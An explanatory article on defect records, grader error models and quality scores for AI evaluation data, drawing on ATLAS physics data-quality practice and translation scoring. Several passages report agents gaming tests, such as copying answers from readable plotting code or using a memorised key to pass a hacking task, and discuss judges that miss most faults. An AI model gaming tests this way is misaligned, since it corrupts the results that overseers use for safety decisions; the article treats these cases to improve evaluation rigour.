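# Quality monitoring of evaluation and training data before it informs safety decisions

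## What is data quality monitoring, and why do safety decisions depend on it?

Data quality monitoring means checking data as they come in, recording what is wrong with them, and deciding which uses they can support. Large physics experiments do this routinely. ATLAS, a particle detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, reads out over 100 million electronic channels, some of which occasionally malfunction because of a surge of noise or a high-voltage trip. A crew in the control room watches automated checks day and night. Staff mark the stretches of data affected by a fault, and a team of experts decides whether they are usable. *ATLAS data quality operations and performance for 2015-2018 data-taking* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2019) reports that 95.6% of the proton collision data recorded at the detector's main energy in those years were judged usable.

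The basic unit of data quality monitoring is the defect, a specific, described way in which a stretch of data departs from what its use requires. *The ATLAS Data Quality Defect Database System* (Golling, Hayward and colleagues, 2011) describes defects as "well-defined, fine-grained, unambiguous occurrences" that affect the quality of recorded data. "Noise in one detector module rose for three minutes" would qualify as a defect, but "The data were poor on Tuesday" would be too vague.

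AI developers, outside evaluators and regulators base safety decisions partly on test results. These are decisions to release, restrict, pause or further train a system on grounds of risk. Test results depend on evaluation data: the tasks, the reference answers, the environments in which a model works, the records of what it did and the grades. Developers also shape a system's behaviour with training data, which include text, demonstrations, preference labels (people's or models' choices between two answers) and tasks with reward functions that score each attempt. Defects occur in all of these, and the practices for catching them are new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards institute, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

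### From a task to a release decision

Suppose a developer tests a new model on a set of dangerous tasks, such as breaking into simulated computer networks, and reports that the model completed 12% of them. An error at any step between writing the tasks and deciding whether to release the model could have made that number wrong.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent (a model that works through tools over many steps) should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. They call this task validity. An agent with the ability can still fail a task that is impossible or ambiguous, and a shortcut can let an agent pass without it. In an airline customer-service test they examined, some requests were deliberately impossible, and an agent that returned nothing scored 38%.

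The model then works in an environment of machines, files and tools. A capable model fails if a tool crashes, and an incapable one can succeed if an earlier run leaves the answers in memory. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that tool-use errors account for more than half of failed tasks in many agent evaluations, though such an error is not always a defect in the test. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes test defects, such as a tool listed in the instructions but missing from the environment, from model failures, such as a malformed request that a working tool rejects.

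Each attempt leaves a transcript, the full record of what the model wrote, which tools it called and what the tools returned. A pass rate omits most of this. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers 6,390 attempts at hacking exercises. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%. A pass rate counts those attempts as failures, but they are poor evidence that the model could not do the work.

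A grader, which may be a test script, a person or another model, marks the attempt as passed or failed. Grading has what Zhu and colleagues call outcome validity if a pass means that the task really succeeded. Graders can reject correct answers over trivial differences in form. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that worked out the tension in a rope as P/(3√6). The reference answer was √6P/18, which is equal, but the automatic grader gave the model zero.

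Evaluators must also choose which attempts to count when calculating a pass rate. Twelve passes in 100 planned attempts is a rate of 12%, but if 40 of those attempts crashed before the model could act, the rate among the remaining 60 is 20%. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, excludes runs that failed for infrastructure reasons from its main scores but counts the agent's own invalid tool calls as failures. It also reports how many of the planned runs were scored, which in one group of experiments was 2,062 out of 2,073.

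Finally, the developer compares the 12% with some limit. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that many safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, assume that a model probably cannot do harm with a capability it does not show in tests. How reliable that assumption is depends on the earlier steps.

### A simple measurement model

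Let p be the true rate, the share of attempts that would count as successes in a sound test. Let a be the share of failures that the test wrongly passes, and b the share of successes that it wrongly fails. Then

observed pass rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

The left-hand term counts real successes that the test marks as successes, and the right-hand term counts failures that it passes by mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use this model in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* for tests in which one language model grades another, and they apply it only to grading errors. It also covers broken environments if p stands for what the model would do with everything working, and b then includes successes that a broken tool prevented. Grading errors and broken environments need different remedies, because a second grader who rereads the transcripts can find a wrong mark but not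 a success that never happened.

Now suppose that the developer restricts any model that completes 20% or more of the dangerous tasks.

A defect in an evaluation can hide danger. Suppose a model can complete 40% of the tasks, but a faulty network tool ruins 70% of the attempts that would have succeeded. The grader never marks a failed attempt as a success, so the observed success rate is 0.40 × 0.30 = 12%, and the developer releases the model.

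A defect can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Another model has a true completion rate of 12%. Its tools work, but the grader passes one in ten failures. The observed rate is therefore 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.10 = 20.8%, and the developer restricts a model that its own rule would have allowed at the true rate.

The grader's fault is much smaller than the other one, but it still moves the result across the limit because most attempts at these tasks fail, which leaves many failures to mismark. When an ability is rare, false passes can outnumber real successes. If a model actually completes 1% of the tasks and the grader passes 5% of failures, the observed pass rate is about 6%, and five in six of those passes are false.

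An imperfect grader generally overstates the success rates of weak models and understates those of strong ones. If a is the share of failures it marks as successes and b is the share of successes it marks as failures, the two kinds of error cancel when the true success rate p equals a/(a + b). In Lee and colleagues' example, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so the crossover is at 75%. The observed rate is too high below that point and too low above it. The same grader also shrinks differences between models. Two models with true rates of 10% and 60% would appear at 36% and 66%, reducing a 50-point gap to 30. When a + b = 1, the observed rate equals a for every model and the gap disappears. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) has to exclude this case before it can apply its correction. Running more tasks reduces the random error in the observed rate but not the bias.

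### False reassurance and false alarm

Whether an error makes a system look safer depends on what the test measures. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, separates tests of whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended from tests of what it could enable someone, or itself, to accomplish. An error that wrongly records a pass makes a model look safer in a test of behaviour but more dangerous in a test of dangerous capability.

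| | Test wrongly fails attempts (b) | Test wrongly passes attempts (a) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test | False reassurance | False alarm |
| Test of good behaviour | False alarm | False reassurance |

So the most worrying errors in a capability test are broken tools, strict answer keys and unnoticed refusals, while in a behaviour test the most worrying error is a lenient grader. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that judged agents handling transactions over several turns of conversation, and found that it caught roughly a fifth of the kinds of fault present. If the same proportion held for individual conversations, an agent that misbehaved in 10% of them would show a fault rate of 2%. Even if such a judge reported no faults, the agent could still be misbehaving often.

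Broken tools can also make behaviour tests misleading. An agent whose session crashes does nothing harmful, and a careless evaluator would count that as restraint. *From Evidence to Action* explicitly rules this out by counting an unscored run as neither a refusal nor a successful decision not to act.

False alarms can hold back a sound system or send researchers after a problem that does not exist, though most people consider them less serious than missed dangers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) nearly reported a false alarm. The study tested models inside commercial agent software on questions about social bias, where the right answer is often "unknown". No model chose that answer, which looked like a dramatic increase in bias. The loading code had dropped the answer options from the prompt, so the models could not pick "unknown" or any other option. Another bug in the same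 project caused the pronoun "I", in replies that began "I can determine that", to be scored as answer I. This produced a 48-point gap between two software packages on a factual test, which fell to 15 points once Gringras fixed the bug. Both false results had plausible explanations, and Gringras caught them by reading the raw prompts and replies.

### Wrong reference answers and strong models

Errors in the answer key are a form of b, and they matter more as models get better. Suppose 5% of the reference answers are wrong, these errors are spread evenly across the tasks, and a model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. A perfect model then scores 95%.

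| True rate | Observed rate | Share of marked failures that were really correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 31% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 83% |
| 100% | 95% | 100% |

Errors in the answer key barely affect the assessment of the weak model, but they account for most of the points the strong model still loses. Correct answers alone could never trigger a rule that restricted models scoring above 96%. A model that did score 98% would be suspected of contamination, meaning that its training data included test tasks or their answers, since the easiest way to match a wrong answer is to have seen it.

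An error rate of five per cent is plausible. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate that label errors average at least 3.3% across ten widely used test sets. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that mislabelled or badly posed questions caused more than half of models' apparent errors on most of the older benchmarks it rechecked. In 2026, Ansari and colleagues' physicists audited 308 apparent errors by a model and found that only 19 were the model's own. Those questions were about physics, but a test of dangerous knowledge with an equally bad answer key would also understate what a model can do, and the understatement would be greatest for the most capable models.

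### The same path for training data

Training data affect safety decisions indirectly, by shaping the model that is later tested. Developers collect text and demonstrations, people or models supply preference labels, and reward functions score attempts at tasks. Scraped text may contain the test itself. A demonstration may present a careless action as a good one, and a hurried labeller may choose the more agreeable of two answers over the more accurate one.

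A reward function is a grader whose marks the model learns from, so a and b apply here too, with different consequences. When a is high, training rewards failed work that looks finished, and when b is high, it penalises correct work. Ansari and colleagues warn that developers who optimise for flawed benchmarks risk doing both. An evaluator can fix a broken tool and rerun the test, but by the time a developer finds a broken reward function, the model has already learned from it. Contamination is a defect in the training data that inflates the pass rate in the test. This tends to cause a false alarm in a dangerous-capability test and false reassurance in a test of good behaviour.

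### Fit for which use?

Clean, complete data can still be wrong for the question being asked. In 2018, ATLAS recorded collisions during short beam scans that the Large Hadron Collider ran within ordinary data-taking, but typical physics analyses do not use them. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) raises the same issue for AI, where a score on a mathematics benchmark may be good evidence that a model can solve mathematics tests but much weaker evidence that it can reason in general. Results can also depend on the scaffold, the software that wraps a model and feeds it prompts. Gringras found that one kind of scaffold lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points on average, so a result for the bare model is a doubtful basis for releasing it inside that scaffold.

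This is why a single verdict of "good data" is of limited help. A quality score summarises how good a dataset or item is in one number, usually by combining several measures such as completeness and agreement between graders. A veto rule excludes data that have a named defect, whatever their quality score. *Operation and performance of the ATLAS semiconductor tracker* (2014) describes how the silicon tracker team used such rules. The team excluded data with "intolerable" defects from physics analysis but kept data with "tolerable" ones, such as the loss of more than 40 modules from the readout, because tracking still worked well enough. A gate is the point at which someone applies the scores and rules to decide whether data are admissible, on hold or inadmissible for a stated use.

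A cybersecurity test from December 2026 shows how much the quality of data can depend on its stated use. AISI had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a router error had let the models reach protected internal systems without first compromising the outer machines. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's researchers as saying that the models had begun "from a position of assumed compromise".

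A quality score based on completed runs and intact transcripts would be high, but it would not show which conclusions the runs can support. The runs are unfit as evidence that these models can break into such a network from outside, and a veto rule should exclude them for that use. They are strong evidence of what the models can do once they have a foothold, although the models' safeguards were off and no human team was defending the network. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, an article on the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro, reports that AISI judged the findings to support OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, while its deputy technology chief cautioned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.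 AISI plans to run the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

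## What should a record of a defect contain?

A later user of the Zero Energy runs needs to know what went wrong and in which runs, so labeling the data "good" or "bad" would not be enough. ATLAS came to the same conclusion after storing verdicts on data quality throughout 2010.

### The colour flags of 2010

In 2010 the ATLAS experiment gave each of about 100 detector parts a coloured flag for every run (one continuous stretch of recording). Green meant fine, yellow caution, red bad, black disabled and grey undecided. Automated monitors, control-room staff and experts working after the run each set their own flags, and software merged these into a final set that determined which data physicists could use.

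Golling and colleagues report that staff had to reduce every problem to one of these colours within days, so whoever found an unfamiliar fault had to guess how much it would harm physics results. Several of those guesses were wrong, and staff later had to change the database.

The flags also did not record the cause of a defect. A red flag might stand for noise, a voltage trip or a readout failure, and the reason was recorded only if someone had typed it into a comment box. To find all the data with one kind of fault, a physicist had to search the comments for likely words. Most physicists did not know why particular data were missing from their lists. New staff also needed a lot of training before they used the colours as their predecessors had, because several problems could lead to the same colour.

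Having a yellow flag as well as green and red meant that staff had to define two boundaries instead of one. The meaning of yellow drifted from "caution" to "expected recoverable", so two yellow flags set at different times could mean different things. The lists for physics analysis did not allow yellow, so someone had to change each yellow flag to green or red first. Afterwards, it was often hard to see how the final colour related to the original.

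### Storing problems and computing verdicts

ATLAS replaced the flags during the shutdown of winter 2010–2011. The new database stores problems, and separate stored rules determine which data to use based on those problems. Experts can change the rules without changing the record of what happened.

The system divides each run into short stretches, typically a minute long, called luminosity blocks. Each kind of problem is a *primary defect*, which is either present or absent in a given block, with no "caution" status in between. When a new kind of problem turns up, an expert creates a defect with a description of what it covers, and staff start marking the affected blocks, even if nobody knows yet whether the problem matters.

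A *virtual defect* is a rule that lists other defects. It is present in a block if any defect on its list is present there:

virtual defect = defect 1 OR defect 2 OR … OR defect n

A virtual defect's list can include other virtual defects, so experts can combine single faults into broader conditions. For example, one virtual defect covers every muon trigger problem serious enough to exclude data. (Muons are heavier relatives of electrons, and the trigger selects which collisions to record.) Software computes virtual defects each time someone requests them. A physicist studying electrons normally needs to check only the virtual defect for electrons and exclude every block where it is present.

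Suppose a power supply starts malfunctioning in March. Staff record the affected blocks but leave the defect off the electron list because it seems harmless. In May someone shows that it distorts measurements of electrons' energy. An expert adds the defect to the list, which excludes every affected block since March from the next set of electron data. Under the flag system, someone would have had to search the comments for those blocks and recolour them by hand.

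Many defects never lead to data being excluded. Staff use some only to keep track of a problem. Physicists can also deliberately leave a defect out of an exclusion rule and repeat an analysis with the extra data to see whether the result changes.

Each entry includes a comment, the name of the person or program that made it, and a yes/no field for whether the problem is likely to be recoverable, which is what yellow had come to mean. Staff can lock a version of the database to prevent changes. The entries and the rules change separately, so reproducing an old result requires the right version of both. ATLAS links the two version labels so that a physicist has to quote only one.

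ATLAS imported the non-green flags for 2010 data into the new system unchanged, because filling in detailed defects for that year was impractical.

### Keeping unreviewed data out

If a block has no entry for a defect, ATLAS treats the defect as absent. This keeps the database small and saves staff from marking good data, but it would make a block nobody had checked seem perfect. ATLAS therefore uses two kinds of marker that behave like defects but are unrelated to the detector.

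Every block starts with NOTCONSIDERED, which staff remove when a run enters review. Runs that ATLAS never meant for physics analysis keep it permanently. Software sets all the UNCHECKED markers when a run ends. Groups of experts then each review one part of the detector or one kind of particle, and each group removes its own markers when it has finished. The system will not generate an official list of good data while any UNCHECKED marker remains on those data. *ATLAS data quality operations and performance for 2015-2018 data-taking* lists twelve of these groups. They signed off data at weekly meetings, and a new run typically took one to two weeks to clear.

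Data are therefore excluded until someone acts to include them. AI evaluators could treat a batch of transcripts the same way, with separate markers for broken tools, leaked answers and grading errors. A reviewer who had looked only for broken tools would clear only that marker. Without such markers, evaluators couldn't tell whether a test with no recorded defects was sound or had never been reviewed.

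### What the records showed

By June 2011 the database held 619 defects and 172 virtual defects and took up about 33 megabytes. Most defects occurred much less than once per run. Golling and colleagues report that data-entry errors seemed to fall substantially, though their evidence was anecdotal. The system created a new risk that two people would define separate defects for the same problem, so ATLAS let only a small group of experts define new ones. From 2015 to 2018, ATLAS used about 450 primary defects.

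The usable share of ATLAS data rose from 88.8% in 2015 to 93.1% in 2016, 95.7% in 2017 and 97.5% in 2018. Better record-keeping probably explains only a little of this rise, because single incidents often caused the largest losses. ATLAS lost about 6% of its 2015 data because it ran for a time with the innermost layer of its pixel detector switched off while staff adjusted the cooling. In 2017, three runs without the toroid magnets, which bend the paths of muons, lowered the year's cumulative share of usable data from about 98% to 94%. Staff could use the defect records to trace losses like these to a cause, so they knew what to fix.

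Experts can also remove a defect when ATLAS reprocesses data. Bursts of noise in the liquid-argon calorimeter, which measures particles' energy, affect only milliseconds of data, but a defect marks a whole block of about a minute. If experts later locate the bursts more precisely, software can cut out just those milliseconds, and the experts can remove the defect from the block. Staff then repeat the full quality review, because new software or calibrations can introduce new problems.

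Different analyses need different lists of good data. Between March and June 2011, ATLAS recorded 1.25 inverse femtobarns (a unit for the amount of collision data). Analyses used between 1.04 and 1.21 inverse femtobarns, or 83% to 97%, depending on which parts of the detector they needed. A study that does not involve muons may be able to use data taken with the toroid magnets off, and ATLAS can make a special list for it. A single list for every analysis would have had to meet the strictest requirements, and the analyses with the loosest requirements would have lost about 14% of all the data recorded.

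### Defect records in AI testing

AI auditing tools have begun to produce similar records. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Each finding includes a category (instructions, environment or evaluation), a severity, the evidence, an explanation of the problem and why it matters, and a suggested fix. The agent reported 14,024 major issues in 8,819 tasks. Many tasks evidently had more than one, so labeling each task only as "broken" would leave out information.

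Duplicates are a problem in defect records too. The auditing model in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a "one-fix test". If one fix would resolve several findings, the model reports the underlying cause once. It also checks that each finding describes only one problem.

These records mainly describe flaws in tasks. An evaluator who already has results also needs to know which attempts a flaw affected and whether those results can be salvaged. For example, if the agent can read a file that contains the answer, the flaw is present in every attempt but changes the result only when the agent opens the file. ATLAS links a defect to a period of time, and the equivalent in an agent test is a set of attempts.

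### How severe is a defect?

An ATLAS entry has no severity score, because the rules determine how much each problem matters for each use. AI defect records usually have one, but the scales differ. The table compares three of them. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* has a scale for flaws in agent transcripts, Wang and colleagues used another in their audit, and an older one comes from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which describes how software developers screened a set of coding tasks.

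| Score | Agent transcripts (2026) | Coding tasks (2024) | Benchmark audit (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No evidence of a violation | None or minor | No issue |
| 1 | Potential: the signs are ambiguous | Minor | Minor: someone with enough expertise could resolve it |
| 2 | Clear, but with no apparent effect on validity | Severe: discard the task | Major: the task is unsolvable |
| 3 | Impactful: it changes whether attempts pass or fail | Severe: discard the task | (not used) |

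A score of 2 could therefore mean a harmless flaw or a useless task, so a record has to name its scale.

The scale for agent transcripts has specific instructions for each kind of defect. For leaked answers, a 1 means the agent reached material it should not have seen, but the material may not have helped. A 2 means it reached something like a solution but could not pass with that alone, and a 3 means it used the answer and passed. For broken tools, a 2 means the agent worked around the failure, and a 3 means the failure made it fail the task.

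But the scale mixes how sure a reviewer is with how much the defect matters. Scores from 0 to 2 mostly reflect certainty, and the step from 2 to 3 reflects consequences. A suspected leak that would overturn the result if confirmed gets a 1, while a definite but harmless leak gets a 2. In one hacking exercise, a model apparently remembered a secret key from its training data and used it to pass. The human reviewer and both automated scanners gave this a 1 because it was unclear whether remembering a publicly known key broke the rules. Anyone working through the defects from the highest score down would reach this one late, even though its effect on the result was as large as possible.

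Tu and colleagues record severity and confidence separately. Their auditing model estimates the probability that each defect is real. The system labels a finding "confirmed" at 0.8 or above, "likely" from 0.55 and "possible" from 0.3, and drops anything lower. The labels overstate how certain the findings are, because nobody has calibrated the estimates and a finding at 0.8 may not be right 80% of the time.

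### How well do people agree on severity?

*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) catalogues 51 defects in the written instructions for a system of seven AI agents. Calboreanu assigned each defect to one of seven categories and rated its severity as high if it could cause a silent failure, medium if it made the documentation wrong or misleading, and low if it was cosmetic. Four language models then rated 18 of the defects without seeing these labels. Their most common answer matched Calboreanu's severity rating for 13 defects and category for 15.

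Some of those matches would happen by chance. Calboreanu rated 32 of the 51 defects as medium, and two raters who both favour "medium" will often agree without looking closely. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The formula estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a kappa above 0.6 generally acceptable and one above 0.8 strong.

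Kappa was 0.46 for severity and 0.80 for category. The severity kappa implies that the raters would have agreed on nearly 9 of the 18 defects (about 49%) by chance. They agreed on 13, which is about 4 of the 9 possible matches beyond chance, hence 0.46. With seven categories to choose from, chance agreement on category was only about 16%, so the 15 matches there give a higher kappa.

This is weak evidence that severity is hard to judge. With only 18 defects, the 95% confidence interval for the severity figure runs from 0.008 to 0.811, from almost no agreement beyond chance to very strong agreement. The second rater was a panel of language models, and people might have agreed with Calboreanu more or less often. Human ratings of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, show a similar pattern. In *FIGS* (2026), trained people rated its severity on a four-point scale.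 Depending on the measure, they gave the same score 53–55% of the time and were within one point of each other 92–95% of the time.

Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between high and low as no worse than one between high and medium. Weighted kappa penalises larger gaps more. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* uses quadratic weights, so a gap of one point counts 1, two points 4 and three points 9. This is a sensible measure of whether raters see defects in a similar way, but it can make a scale look more reliable for making decisions than it is. If evaluators exclude everything scored 2 or above, raters who give an item a 1 and a 2 are only one point apart but disagree about whether to exclude it.

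When defects are rare, kappa can also be low even though reviewers agree on most transcripts. Suppose two reviewers each flag two transcripts out of 100, with no overlap. They agree on 96, but chance agreement is 96.08%, so kappa is −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found values of −0.01 and −0.02 for a model judging two rare kinds of violation by coding agents, and attributes such scores largely to this effect. A low kappa can still be informative. In the example, the reviewers did not agree on any defective transcript, which the 96% agreement figure does not show. Reporting the counts alongside kappa makes this clear.

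When raters disagree, someone has to decide which score to use. OpenAI had three developers rate each coding task and used the most severe score, so any one of them could get a task discarded. The screening removed 68.3% of the 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI acknowledged that it was probably too strict. If each rater independently rejected 10% of sound tasks, this rule would discard 27% of them. OpenAI also published the individual ratings, so other researchers can apply a different rule. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of another coding benchmark, in which five engineers reviewed each flagged task and disagreements were escalated for further investigation.

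Keeping the individual ratings follows the principle of the ATLAS database, which stores what people observed and computes the verdict from it. Counts also help. Calboreanu supplements the severity ratings with measures such as the number of pairs of files whose data fields do not match. For an agent test, a record could give the number of attempts affected and how many the defect changed from a fail to a pass. Other evaluators could then judge the severity for their own purposes.

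### A sample record

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research. One of its tasks told the agent to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. According to the scanner that flagged the attempt, GPT-5.4 copied both labels from the plotting code without running the scripts.

The record below is based on that case. The task, models, evidence and first severity rating are real, and the other details are invented to complete the example.

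| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Defect | ANSWER-READABLE: a file open to the agent contains the answer, so the agent can pass without doing the task |
| Affected data | Task capsule-9670283; 6 of 10 attempts by GPT-5.4 |
| Evidence | Messages 16–17 of the first transcript: the agent opens the plotting script, which contains both labels |
| Effect on result | False pass in all 6 attempts |
| Severity | Ratings of 3, 3 and 2 on the 0–3 scale for agent transcripts |
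| Confidence | Confirmed: two people read the transcripts |
| Reported by | Scanner running Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompt version 4; 14 July 2026 |
| Link to tested model | None: different developer |
| Recoverable | Yes, by asking for a value that only a full run can produce, then rerunning |
| Versions | Task files 1.2; grader 1.0; this record, revision 3 |
| Access | Evaluators only, until the task is retired |
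| Comment | In the other 4 attempts the agent ran all three scripts |

The record has no field for "use" or "do not use". A separate rule might exclude these six attempts from an estimate of how well the model can reproduce research, while a study of how often models take shortcuts would keep them.

The "recoverable" entry needs some explanation as well as a yes or no. Regrading would not help here, because the transcripts cannot show whether the agent would have succeeded if it had run the scripts. The evaluator has to change the task and rerun it.

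### Where the comparison with physics fails

The sample record's link to the tested model and its access restriction have no counterpart in an ATLAS entry. The record includes these fields because AI models differ from particle detectors in ways that affect how much anyone can trust a defect record.

Unlike a module in the ATLAS detector, which has no stake in the result, an AI agent that has learned to seek high scores may look for a readable answer and use it. The program that reports defects may also be a language model, possibly from the same family as the one under test and with the same blind spots. Calboreanu had models from four companies search a short set of documents for five planted defects. xAI's model missed one defect in all three of its runs, and Anthropic's missed a different one in one of its three runs, but together the four models found all five. The test was very small,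 but it shows why the record should name the exact model that did the checking. If evaluators later discover a blind spot in that model, they can recheck the data it cleared.

A flaw in a task needs an entry that stays open even if no attempt has exploited it yet, and someone has to check it again with each new model. A detector does not learn, so ATLAS can reasonably expect a fault that had no effect on last month's data to have no effect this month, but a new AI model may exploit a flaw that its predecessors ignored. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* reports that models deliberately given the solutions to some tasks often did the work honestly anyway, sometimes even when this meant failing. An evaluator who saw only those transcripts might conclude that the leak was harmless.

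If a published defect record quotes a leaked answer and later ends up in training data, a model can learn the answer, which contaminates the test. ATLAS does not face this risk. Publication is still useful because it lets benchmark maintainers repair the defect and lets others check the auditors' work. One compromise is to restrict access until the task is retired. Another is to leave the answer out, which is why the sample record gives the location of the two labels but not the labels themselves.

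## Can a single quality score decide whether data are used?

Each defect record describes one problem, and someone has to decide whether to use a dataset that may have thousands of them. A common shortcut is to combine all the problems into a single quality score and accept the data if the score is above a threshold.

### How a score is built

The designers of a quality score usually choose a few dimensions of quality and something to measure for each. BatteryLake, a collection of public data on how batteries age, uses a typical set of four dimensions. Before admitting a dataset, its software checks 26 rules across these dimensions (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026). The last column of the table gives possible equivalents for a test of AI agents.

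| Dimension | Examples of BatteryLake's rules | Possible measure for an agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The dataset has the required signals and charging cycles | Share of planned attempts with a full transcript |
| Validity | Columns have the right names, types and units | Share of transcripts that software can read without errors |
| Consistency | Timestamps never run backwards | Share of attempts that two graders mark the same way |
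| Accuracy | Voltage is physically plausible for the battery's chemistry | Share of grades that an expert confirms |

Data can do well on three of these and still be useless. A file that gives currents in milliamps but labels them as amps can be complete, correctly formatted and consistent throughout, yet wrong by a factor of a thousand. In BatteryLake, the accuracy rules catch such mistakes.

The designers then put each measure on a common scale, such as 0 to 1, and give it a weight. The score is the weighted average:

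score = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

Here each d is the result for one dimension, each w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1.

### The compensation problem

Suppose a batch of graded test results scores 0.98 for completeness, 0.97 for validity, 0.99 for consistency and 0.20 for accuracy. With equal weights, the average is 0.785, so the batch passes a threshold of 0.75 even though four in five of the grades are wrong.

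High scores on three dimensions have compensated for a disastrous score on the fourth. Other ways of combining the same numbers allow less compensation.

| Method | Score for this batch | Lowest accuracy that can pass at 0.75 if the rest is perfect | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.785 | 0 | A gain of 0.1 on one dimension makes up for a loss of 0.1 on another |
| Geometric mean | 0.66 | 0.32 | Doubling one dimension makes up for halving another |
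| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.75 | Nothing makes up for the weakest dimension |

The geometric mean multiplies the four numbers and takes the fourth root. This batch fails under that score, and a zero on any dimension makes the score zero. But a batch would still pass if only a third of the grades were right and everything else was perfect.

Taking the minimum prevents high scores from making up for a low one, but it ignores the other three scores. A batch that scored 0.20 on all four dimensions would get the same score as this one. A minimum of 0.70 also counts the same whether it comes from completeness or accuracy, though losing 30% of the attempts at random may do little harm and misgrading 30% of them could easily reverse a conclusion.

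Changing the weights is another option. If accuracy counts for 30% instead of 25% and the other dimensions share the rest equally, the arithmetic mean falls to 0.746 and the batch fails. The verdict then depends on five percentage points in a weight that somebody chose, probably without much evidence.

### Counting errors by severity

A score can also start from individual defects. People who grade translations do this with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that dates from 2014. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) sets out its current form.

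An evaluator reads a sample of the translation and marks each error with a type, such as mistranslation or omission, and a severity. The default severity levels are:

| Severity | Meaning | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A matter of preference, or not the translator's fault | 0 |
| Minor | Limited effect on how usable or understandable the text is | 1 |
| Major | Serious effect on how usable or understandable the text is | 5 |
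| Critical | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious harm | 25 |

Each error type also has a weight, normally 1. The penalty for a group of errors is the number of errors × the severity multiplier × the type weight. *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), part of an MQM tutorial, gives the example of a translation with ten minor errors of weight 1 and two major errors of weight 2. The minor errors add 10 points and the major ones add 2 × 5 × 2 = 20, for a total of 30.

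The raw score adjusts for the length of the sample:

raw score = 100 − 100 × penalty points / words

If the sample has 2,000 words, the raw score is 98.5. Most usable translations score close to 100, which makes raw scores hard to interpret, so many users stretch the scale:

calibrated score = 100 − (points per 1,000 words) × (100 − pass mark) / (points allowed per 1,000 words)

The number of points allowed depends on what the text is for. Lommel and colleagues suggest that a client might allow 5 points per 1,000 words in a legal text and 28 in technical help that users write for one another. The sample has 15 points per 1,000 words. With a pass mark of 85, it fails as a legal text with a score of 55 but passes as technical help with a score of 92. Because the score depends on the intended use, someone who sees only "92" needs to know which use it was calculated for.

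Dividing penalties by length also lets a long text compensate for a critical error. Such an error by definition makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, but its 25-point penalty is within the allowance for a 1,000-word help article. A 5,000-word sample of a legal text could also pass with one critical error if it had no other mistakes. The European Parliament's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024) uses different multipliers (50, 150 and 1,500, divided by the number of characters) but has the same problem. One critical error of weight 1 reduces a 1,500-character sample to 0 out of 100, while a 15,000-character sample with the same error gets 90.

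Many systems for grading translations therefore add a veto rule, under which one critical error fails a translation whatever its score. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026), experts graded 60 AI translations of passages by the ancient Greek physician Galen, with a pass mark of 87. Adding the rule changed 9 of the 60 from a pass to a fail. The pass rate fell from 96.7% to 86.7% for a work of medical theory and from 63.3% to 43.3% for a book of drug recipes.

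They passed on the score alone because one critical error in a passage of about 215 words lowers the score by 25/215, or 11.6 points, to 88.4.

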